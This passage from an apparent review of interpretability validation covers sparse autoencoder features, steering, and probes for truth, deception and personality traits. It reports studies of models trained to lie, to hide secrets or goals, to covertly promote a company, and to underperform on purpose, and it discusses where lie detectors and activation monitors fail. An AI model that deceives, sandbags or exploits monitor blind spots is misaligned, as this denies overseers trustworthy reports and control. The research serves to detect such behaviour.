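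Steering usually changed the intended property in the expected direction, but it also changed others. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the autoencoder and the language model. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. The four properties have 11 values in total, so a feature that moved them all equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The features did better than that on average, and a few scored above 1, but steering "positive sentiment" would often have changed the apparent subject or tense as well.

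### Why selective features did not give selective control

The measures of selective activity depend on the autoencoder's encoder, which computes a feature's activation. The steering experiments depend on the decoder, because they add the feature's decoder vector to the network's activity. Zhang and Wang consider it normal for a feature's encoder and decoder directions to differ, because the encoder controls when the feature is active and the decoder controls what it contributes.

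Suppose a network's later layers use one number for sentiment and another for tense. A feature whose encoder weights are (1, 0) responds only to sentiment. If its decoder vector is (0.8, 0.6), setting the feature to 10 adds 8 to the sentiment number and 6 to the tense number. A study of when the feature is active would find no connection with tense. Even a decoder vector of (1, 0) could have side effects, because later layers may use the sentiment number for several purposes.

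Zhang and Wang found the opposite mismatch in another Pythia model. One feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the test, but only 7 times together, so labels based on their top examples would differ. Yet adding either feature's decoder vector raised the model's score for the same next word, "aim", by a similar amount.

Mueller and colleagues also considered whether the unintended changes came from interactions between features. They steered pairs of features together and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sums predicted the combined effects almost perfectly, with *R²* between 0.98 and 1. But effects can add up even when each feature changes more than one property. If one feature raises sentiment by 2 and "science" by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 3, their effects add up exactly when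 steering both raises sentiment by 2.5 and "science" by 4.

Steering at five times the maximum activation may have made the side effects worse, since it is far outside the network's normal range. The results also depend on the last-layer probes being accurate under these conditions. The results are good evidence that correlations do not guarantee selective control, but weaker evidence about how much a feature at its ordinary strength affects other concepts.

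### What discovery scores identify

Researchers commonly look for the features behind a behaviour by scoring how closely each feature's activation rises and falls with it across ordinary prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that these scores cannot, in general, determine what will happen if someone changes a feature. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies only for the combinations of activations that occur in them.

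In the simplest example, two numbers are always equal. The output depends only on the second number but correlates perfectly with both. A probe that reads the first number predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the output will not change. More prompts of the same kind would not reveal the error. Researchers can find it by changing one number without the other, or by calculating the gradient from the network's weights, as TCAV does.

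In one example, Gemma-2-9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting the highest-ranked feature to zero barely changed this probability, but zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The gradient approximately predicted both results.

Guo and colleagues set individual features to zero in four language models and checked whether the output rose or fell as predicted. When there was any effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and probes in 17 to 35 per cent. The probes did worse than a coin toss partly because they read only the last word of the prompt, so they predicted no change for features active only on earlier words, which counted as a wrong answer.

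Gradients are accurate only for modest changes. When the researchers steered a feature by its maximum activation, gradients still predicted the direction of nearly all effects. But at five times that strength, which Mueller and colleagues had used, most predictions were off by more than half the size of the estimate. Gradients also don't show whether the feature ranked 23rd represents Turkey, languages or something else.

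### Correct directions that never become active

Researchers sometimes test an autoencoder on a small artificial network whose true attributes they know. They usually count an attribute as recovered if some feature's decoder vector points in nearly the same direction as the attribute's vector. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined whether features that pass this test behave as expected.

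The artificial network compressed 32 attributes into 8 numbers and retained 22 of the attributes. A good autoencoder recovered all 22, judged by the common cosine similarity threshold of 0.90. Yet for 2 of the 22, the matching feature was never active when the attribute was present, although the similarity was above 0.999.

The network had saved space by storing some pairs of attributes in opposite directions along one line, and the autoencoder had learned one feature per line. Activations cannot be negative, so each of these features was active for one attribute in its pair and never for the other. The usual comparison ignores the sign of a match, so it counted each feature as a match for both attributes. The features were useless for monitoring the two attributes they missed, but they still worked for steering. Forcing a feature to a negative value raised the missed attribute's output at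 least 200 times as much as the other outputs.

In a poorer autoencoder, 3 of 18 recovered attributes had inactive features. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 77 per cent, but this comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of 22 matches, most of which did not reach the 0.90 threshold.

Bal also tested an autoencoder for GPT-2, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match. One of the seven matching features was never active on its concept, but the sample is too small to estimate how often this happens. When Bal ignored the threshold, one feature was the nearest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with similarities between 0.30 and 0.70, so these matches would not give the feature a single label.

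### Retraining from another starting point

If features are real parts of a network, a second autoencoder trained on the same activity should find them again. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as found again if another autoencoder had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

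On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders, but many features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Their machine-written labels tended to describe fragments of spelling, and 38.9 per cent contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3 per cent of the labels for stable features. Labels for stable features more often described phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings.

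Removing unstable features also made much less difference than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many to allow for the unstable features' lower activity. They chose the features of each kind at random and measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt GPT-2's activity and how well GPT-2 then predicted the next word.

The unstable features were more than noise, because as a group they occupied a limited region of the space of possible activity, and this region was much the same in every autoencoder. The autoencoders differed in how they divided it up. Similarly, two surveyors could describe every position in a field exactly, one by distances north and east and the other by distances north-east and north-west. Both descriptions would be correct, even though neither of the second surveyor's directions corresponds to "north".

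The 75 per cent figure may overstate reliability because it is based only on decoder vectors. Bal's inactive features show that a nearly perfect decoder vector does not determine when a feature is active. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts two features as the same only if both their decoder vectors and their encoder weights match.

Researchers can also increase stability directly. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features that reappeared most often and used them to initialize new autoencoders, which reconstructed the model's activity about as well as ordinary ones. But agreement between runs is useful evidence only if the runs could have produced different features. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), an earlier method called archetypal autoencoders appeared stable only because its runs shared a starting point.

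### Parts of the network or products of the dictionary

Researchers call an autoencoder's full set of features its *dictionary*, and this evidence supports two views of what the dictionary contains. The first is that features are units the network uses, and that training the autoencoder uncovers them. The stable features support this view best, because they appear whatever the starting point and removing them damages the network's predictions. In Bal's artificial network, where the right answer was known, most of the good autoencoder's features were active on their attributes and had specific effects when removed.

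On the other view, features are a convenient summary of activity, and another equally accurate summary would contain different features. *Case Study* leans towards this view, because an autoencoder constructs the features it is then used to measure. The "restaurant complaint" feature in the invented example exists because it lowers the penalty, whether or not later layers use restaurant complaints as a category. The dependence on dictionary size, the division of one concept among about ten features and the unstable group all fit this view.

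The choice between these views matters more for whether the network uses a feature than for whether the feature tracks its concept. A feature that is active on every complaint and on nothing else measures complaints in text, even if another autoencoder would have split it in two. Someone could reasonably use it to search a million conversations. But a feature that exists in only one autoencoder is weak support for the claim that the network refused a request because its "harmful request" feature was active. That claim would need evidence from changing the network's activity, and preferably the same result with features from a second autoencoder.

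Each view may be right about different features in the same dictionary. *Case Study* concludes that the strongest individual features have some causal support, while most have little more than a label. It also notes that comparisons with other methods, such as probes, are largely missing. A multitrait-multimethod matrix would need those comparisons.

### Translating activity directly into text

Some newer methods translate a network's activity directly into words, without a fixed dictionary. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic presented *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about their own internal activity in ordinary language. A researcher can ask about whatever seems relevant instead of searching thousands of labels. Another method, the *Jacobian lens*, uses gradients to build a fixed linear map for each layer. The map converts the layer's activity into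 a list of words for the concepts the model is representing.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens. The original averaged gradients over many positions in the text, some noisy enough to spoil the result. The new version groups similar activity, gives little weight to groups that produce poor readouts, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it more reliably revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. The filtering should be checked separately, because removing odd words can make a readout look more sensible without making it more accurate.

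A translation into sentences raises the same questions as a label and is harder to score. An oracle asked what a model is planning might give a fluent answer based on the general topic of the conversation, without detecting any plan. One test would be to change the plan while keeping the topic the same, and check that the answer changes too. Researchers could do this in the Sokoban experiments because they knew which route the agent would take. For most questions that people want to ask a language model, they have no known answer to compare against.

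*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing goal of breaking networks down into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned from reverse-engineering networks to more immediately practical work (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

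Lindsey also gives a practical reason for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more. That makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity. Researchers who investigate a model's misbehaviour also often need to know what it was "thinking" when it acted. The validity of a text translation would depend on its use, as Messick argued for tests. A translation that is often wrong can still help someone decide which conversations to examine, but a translation that shows no problem is poor evidence that a conversation is safe.

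## Truth and deception in language models

A reader can tell from a restaurant review whether it praises the service. It is harder to tell whether a language model was lying when it wrote a sentence, because that depends on what the model represents as true and perhaps on what it was trying to achieve. A probe labelled "truth", "lying" or "deception" could be measuring any of at least five things:

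- The statement is true.
- The model represents the statement as true.
- The model asserts something that it represents as false.
- The model intends to mislead someone.
- Someone told the model to be dishonest.

A language model's false statements, the statements it represents as false, its misleading statements, and the statements it makes when told to lie often overlap, but not always. A model that has learned a wrong date can state it while representing it as true. A model writing a novel produces sentences it represents as false without misleading anyone, and a sales chatbot can mislead a customer using only true statements. A model that someone has told to lie may still make true statements.

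### Two starting points

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a representation of factual truth by recording the activity of LLaMA-2 models on simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They excluded deception and false answers given on request from their definition of truth. They also chose facts that the models almost certainly knew, so the true statements were nearly the same as the statements the models represented as true.

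Probes that seem to detect truth may instead detect how likely the text is, since true sentences are usually more probable than false ones. Negation can reverse this pattern. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained only to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some statements of this kind, which is evidence that the models represent something about truth beyond likelihood. Truth probes trained on comparisons of numbers were also more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, but this result is less informative because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in those statements.

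Marks and Tegmark also added their truth direction to the models' activity on false statements. In one model, this moved the verdict 85 per cent of the way from its usual value for false statements to its usual value for true ones. But a direction computed from likely and unlikely text moved it 70 per cent of the way, so the effect is weak evidence that "truth" is the right label. Marks and Tegmark also could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

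*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model might develop a direction that separates true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that separates them can predict later text better. The paper reproduces such a direction in a very small network. If this explanation is right, the direction could partly reflect how truthful the surrounding text is.

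In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect the intention to mislead. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They trained a linear probe to predict which instruction the model had received, leaving out the last five words or word fragments of the reply, which usually determine whether the statement is true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes this method.

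The training labels therefore recorded whether the model was instructed to be dishonest, not whether it intended to mislead. Yet the probe also separated deceptive from honest replies with an AUROC above 0.96 in scenarios such as concealing insider trading. This is convergent evidence that the instruction and the deceptive behaviour share something inside the model. The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) identified an error in how the code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 per cent.

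### When the true answer and the model's answer coincide

If a model answers truthfully throughout a probe's training data, the true answer always matches the answer it will give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this *perfect aliasing* and studies it with a game. The model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

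| | Secret bit is 0 | Secret bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An ally asks | Answer is 0 | Answer is 1 |
| A rival asks | Answer is 1 | Answer is 0 |

In the ally row, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so labeling the data with either one produces the same training set and the same probe. Only the rival row can show whether the probe predicts the secret bit or the prescribed answer. The two labels are opposites there, so a probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1.

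Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards to play the game. The model had to reply with one of two letters, whose meanings changed on every trial, so the bit was not tied to a particular letter. It deceived the rival on every trial tested. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials. Someone who saw only this figure might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe or had stopped representing it.

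Jayabahu trained new probes on data that also included rival trials labelled with the secret bit, and they scored 1.000 on the same rival test trials. The bit was therefore still decodable, and the ally-trained probes had been tracking something closer to the prescribed answer. The new probes also had about twice as much training data, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from separating the bit from the prescribed answer.

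Aliasing does not guarantee that a probe will follow the answer. In another experiment, Jayabahu used several wordings to instruct Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe trained on that wording and a probe trained on a different one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. But on the same set of rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. Accuracy in truthful contexts could not have revealed this difference.

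The successful probes may have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu made a model work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is hard to explain by copying. However, no model deceived reliably in this version of the game. There is also no evidence that the reward-trained Gemma used the direction these probes found, because adding it to the model's activity made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

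The rival trials separate truth from output, but they would not be enough to train a lie detector. If a model lies to every rival and never to an ally, "the model is lying" and "the model is talking to a rival" have the same labels in all four cells of the table. Separating them requires trials in which the model tells a rival the truth. Instructing a model to be dishonest creates the same problem. When Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no value for the bit, and so could not be lies, probes still distinguished honest from dishonest instructions.

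### Role-play and other rivals

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on role-play to find out what they track. Three language models played 15 characters whose beliefs contradict known facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The dataset contains 8,916 replies. For each question and model, it pairs a truthful reply from the ordinary assistant with a false one from the character. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said.

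In this form, the instruction to play a character gives away which replies are false. The researchers therefore made a second comparison in which both replies followed the character's instruction. They also built three tests that set truth against a rival:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more likely than the true one.
- In the persona-belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13, but the instruction does not tell it to say so.
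- In the compliance test, the user might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The probe then scores "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it.

The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked the false answer higher. The second row is von Klinski and colleagues' adaptation of the first, and the last is their own probe.

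| What the probe learned from | Characters, own instructions | Characters, same instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
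| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
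| Chat statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most earlier probes scored fairly well in the first column of results. When both replies followed the same instruction, the score of the probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of the probe trained on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. In the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception scored 0.956, but it scored 0.196 and 0.000 elsewhere, which suggests that it was not measuring truth either.

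A probe that confuses lying with disobedience can mistake honest answers for lies when a model's instructions favour lying. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. An airline executive asked whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but a probe trained on the standard honest and dishonest instructions flagged the reply as deceptive.

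von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on questions where the instruction required the wrong answer, much as Jayabahu added rival trials. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are therefore unsurprising. The 0.976 on characters is better evidence, because the probe had not trained on any characters. But rivals that nobody has named may remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect in all three tests and still scored only 0.171 on characters with the same instruction.

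Whether a low score on role-played characters is an error depends on the construct being measured. If a model plays a flat-earther at a user's request, its reply is false but need not mislead anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such role-play is deception. In one scenario meant to test honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent lying to the President and described the agent's posture and facial expression between lines of dialogue, as if writing fiction.

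Instructions may also change what a model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They concluded that its belief about its identity had probably changed. If so, "I am Qwen" is false but not a lie, so a truth probe should score it as false and a lie probe should score it as honest.

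Smith and colleagues also distinguish learned reflexes from deception that depends on a view of someone else's mind. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes. To find out, a researcher would have to change what Alice seems to know or suspect and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Sixteen probes for kinds of deception

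Natarajan and colleagues suspected that deception was too varied for one probe to detect. They used a language model to write pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, and seven control pairs for behaviour such as joking and role-play. They trained a probe for each pair on Gemma 2 9B and correlated the probes' scores across all their test examples. The probes fell into five clusters.

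| Probes in the cluster | Correlation within the cluster |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.84–0.97 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.52–0.90 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.58–0.74 |
| Counterfeit | One probe only |
| The seven controls | 0.47–0.84 |

Natarajan and colleagues take the high correlations to mean that many of the probes detect the same underlying mechanism. However, the probes for evasion, forgery and white lies share almost everything except their labels, including the language model, the layer, the training facts, the type of classifier and the source of the instructions. Their agreement is therefore weak convergent evidence for a general representation of deceptive intent.

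In the multitrait-multimethod matrix, the correlations between these probes go in the cells for different constructs measured by the same method. High values there are evidence against treating the probes' labels as separate constructs. If a probe correlates with the "white lie" probe at 0.84 or more, there is little reason to think it measures forgery in particular. The correlations cannot show whether the shared variance comes from deceptive intent or from the shared method.

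The control probes used the same method but form a separate cluster, which is some evidence that the method does not account for all of the correlations. But the controls also correlate with one another at 0.47 to 0.84, although joking, ignorance and protecting privacy have little in common. Differences between the test datasets could also raise all of these correlations. For example, if every probe gives higher scores to long replies, pooling datasets of long replies with datasets of short ones will make the probes appear to agree. Calculating the correlations within each dataset would help to rule this out. A fuller test would measure forgery and white lies by a second method, such as probes trained on lies that the model produced itself.

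If the labels are right, each probe should do best on its own kind of deception. The researchers generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of these sets, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the standard probe on 12. Some matching probes scored very high, such as 0.999 for evasion and 0.989 for forgery, but many other probes also did well on those sets. The probes are therefore somewhat specific to the kinds of deception they are labeled with, but less so than the labels suggest.

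On ten existing datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised this to 0.797, but that exaggerates the benefit because the choice was made after seeing the results. The probe that performed best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. The choice is therefore partly reproducible, although a probe can suit a dataset for reasons unrelated to its label.

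Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found even less transfer between kinds of lies. They tested probes on lies about the model's identity, a user's gender and hazardous knowledge. Six types of probe trained on other data had average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.48, at or below chance. Probes trained and tested within each dataset averaged 0.93. These probes could detect lies within each dataset, but they may have relied on features specific to it, and their success gives little support for applying one label to all these lies.

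### Useful detectors and claims about belief

A lie detector may be useful even if it measures something other than lying. Cooney and colleagues separate a "weak hope", that lie detectors will help auditors find bad behaviour, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe that tracks general misbehaviour can still fulfil the weak hope. If people use it to choose which of a million conversations to read, its usefulness depends on how many harmful ones it finds and how many false alarms it raises.

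For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of them containing falsehoods. In simulated tasks, the best probes flagged more of AI agents' harmful steps than a language model reading the agents' actions did, at the same rate of false alarms. Someone who only needs to know which steps to inspect can rely on that comparison without having to define deception.

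This defence holds only when the probe is used in conditions similar to those it was tested in. A probe that detects disobedience will flag lies where lying is against the rules, but it will miss them when a company instructs its chatbot to conceal a product fault. Knowing what a probe measures helps people predict such failures.

Cooney and colleagues found that two lie-detection probes were less accurate on lies that models had been trained to tell than on lies they were instructed to tell. They trained models to hold and deny a secret, such as the user's gender, and kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the secret. A probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on instructed lies but 0.52 on trained lies, where guessing would give 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and on honest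 replies. A probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

An explanation such as "the model denied having a hidden goal because it was lying" belongs to the strong hope. It requires evidence that the model represented the denial as false and that this representation affected its output. Smith and colleagues had discussed knowing falsehood as a more tractable target than deceptive intent, though it still depends on the model's beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues adopted knowing falsehood as their target. In their best test, two models denied having a particular goal, but only one of them had it. The text of the denials did not show which model was lying, but the probe's scores separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

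This is strong discriminant evidence that the probe does not respond to anything visible in the conversation. But training had taught the lying model to deny that goal, so the probe might respond to a trained denial rather than a represented falsehood. A useful control would be a model trained to truthfully deny a goal it does not have.

Two further results show how theory and measurement depend on each other. One model secretly promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94 per cent of its denials to business customers and 2 per cent of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, when serving free users, does not "believe" it has the goal. The probe also did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model trained to underperform at maths. They argue that this model may not have represented its habit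 when asked about it, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of it.

In the maths case, the researchers tested the revised theory on new data, as Cronbach and Meehl required. The explanation for free users has less support because it rests largely on the probe it is meant to defend. An independent check would have to establish what the model believes while it says otherwise, and Cooney and colleagues point out that this is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore validate a lie probe only on lies that another method can already identify.

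## Personality and agency traits in AI assistants

Researchers can train a model to tell a particular lie and then check whether a lie probe detects it, but they have no comparable way to give a model a known amount of agreeableness or persistence. Evidence for such traits usually comes from questionnaires, ratings or counts of some behaviour, each of which could measure something other than the trait.

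### Building and using a persona vector

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a language model's activity that are meant to represent character traits. One of the traits was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researcher writes some instructions that encourage a trait and others that discourage it, and the model answers the same questions under both. For the trait "evil", one question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and an evil reply is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet.

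A second language model, the *judge*, scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researcher discards replies that fail on either score. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses the same method and sets the pass mark at 50. The persona vector is one layer's average activity over the remaining replies that show the trait, minus its average over the opposite replies.

Researchers monitor a trait in a model by measuring how far the model's activity lies along the trait's vector, and they steer the model by adding a multiple of that vector to the activity while it generates text. They also use these vectors to track how a trait changes during further training and to filter out training data that might strengthen it.

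The main test of a persona vector is whether steering raises the judge's score for the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings. A higher score is convergent evidence, but a judge also chose the replies that define the vector. If the judge mistakes rudeness for evil, the vector will contain rudeness and the judge will score the resulting rude replies as evil. This worry is realistic because Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the "evil" and "impolite" vectors changed in parallel during a model's training, and suggest that the two may be intertwined.

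They also built "evil" vectors from three kinds of text (descriptions of a character, dialogue and narration) and used each vector to steer all three. The average evil score rose by 3.7 to 25.5 points from a baseline below 2, and eight of the nine increases were statistically significant. So the vectors don't depend on one format. But the comparison scored only evil, so it can't distinguish evil from rudeness.

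Zeng and colleagues built vectors for 53 traits in two models. Before steering, both models already scored at least 70 on all nine AI-agent traits, such as "autonomous" and "collaborative". Steering raised these scores by an average of only 3.8 points in one model and 2.4 in the other. When every score is already near the top, a judge's ratings are of little use for telling the traits apart.

### Five traits and one agency axis

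Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, counted a model's actions instead of asking a judge to rate them. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, worked on 50 simulated tasks in which it could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help.

| Trait | Examples of high expression | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts without asking permission | Whether the model never asked the user |
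| Tool-use eagerness | Gathers information unprompted | Number of tool calls, not counting questions to the user |
| Persistence | Retries and varies its strategy | Number of turns |
| Risk calibration | Tries new approaches, tolerates uncertainty | Share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files |
| Deference | Takes instructions literally, avoids challenging them | Whether the model asked the user at least once |

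To find the directions, Yap wrote 1,520 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair meant to bring out a trait strongly and the other to suppress it. Yap used a sparse autoencoder to convert the model's activations on these prompts into features, and trained a linear probe on the features to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Yap then multiplied each feature's decoder vector by its probe weight and added the results to get a steering vector in the model's activation space.

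Adding twice the autonomy vector reduced questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. This is convergent evidence for the label, because a direction built from the wording of prompts also predicted a change in the model's actions.

Yap also measured how each vector affected the other four traits. The table shows the difference between the steered and unsteered averages, in standard deviations, with each vector added at twice its strength.

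| Trait measured | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk calibration | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.52 |

The diagonal cells show whether each vector changed its own trait. The other cells provide the discriminant evidence, which is poor. The tool-use and autonomy vectors each changed the other's trait slightly more than their own. All five vectors made the model more "autonomous", so that change doesn't justify labeling one vector "autonomy" and another "tool-use eagerness". Yap concludes that the vectors mostly move the model along a single agency axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently.

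Two vectors also failed the convergent test. The persistence vector reduced the number of turns, and the deference vector made the model less likely to consult the user.

Some of the overlap comes from how the traits are measured. Autonomy and deference are scored from the same observation with opposite signs, so their rows mirror each other. A model that does nothing also counts as autonomous. At five times its strength, the autonomy vector stopped every tool call in every task, which gave it a perfect autonomy score. At twice their strength, the persistence and risk vectors mostly stopped the model from asking questions without leading it to do much else, so their high autonomy scores may reflect inactivity.

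Yap compared steered runs with unsteered ones but not with runs steered by random vectors. Asking the user made up 78 per cent of the unsteered model's tool calls, so any disturbance that made it ask less would have looked like autonomy.

The risk and tool-use vectors came from the same layer and were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.065), yet both reduced questions to the user. Different directions can therefore have the same effect on behaviour, so a low cosine similarity does not by itself show that two traits are separate. The two probes also predicted their labels about equally well, explaining 79.5 and 79.2 per cent of the variation. But the tool-use vector increased tool calls other than questions by 0.39 standard deviations at its best setting, while the risk vector did not increase them at any setting.

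### Personality features from matched situations

A prompt that encourages a trait may also differ in subject and wording from one that discourages it. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, reduced this problem by pairing opposite reactions to the same situation. They studied the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. In one pair, a boss is relying on someone to finish a project that day. The conscientious reaction is to organise the work to meet the deadline, and the opposite reaction is to procrastinate.

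Researchers wrote 500 pairs of contrasting reactions for each trait and looked for sparse autoencoder features active on many more reactions of one kind than the other. They then steered the model with each candidate and kept those that changed its answers in the expected way. People had to check this selection. Of 723 candidates, a language model approved 286 and three psychologists approved 138, but both approved only 103.

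Finally, the researchers rewrote the pairs with different words and sentence structures. The table shows how many of the 500 high-trait and 500 low-trait reactions activated each selected feature.

| Trait | Original, high | Original, low | Rewritten, high | Rewritten, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 | 45 | 224 | 64 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 | 31 | 349 | 20 |
| Extraversion | 429 | 110 | 446 | 148 |
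| Neuroticism | 322 | 48 | 252 | 101 |
| Openness | 234 | 102 | 208 | 113 |

The matched pairs rule out the situation as an alternative explanation, because both reactions in a pair are to the same situation. The rewritten pairs make it unlikely that most of the features depend on particular words. Neuroticism is a partial exception, because the difference between high and low fell from 274 to 151.

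The feature labelled "conscientiousness" might instead represent praiseworthy behaviour in general. Meeting a deadline sounds better than procrastinating, however one words it, so a feature for praiseworthy behaviour would also pass both tests. The selected feature was active mainly on full stops. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it responds to the meaning of the clause before the full stop. That is plausible, but it means we can't choose between "conscientious" and "praiseworthy" by looking at the words that activate the feature. Pairs in which the careless reaction is the admirable one, such as abandoning a tidy schedule to comfort a friend, would help distinguish the two.

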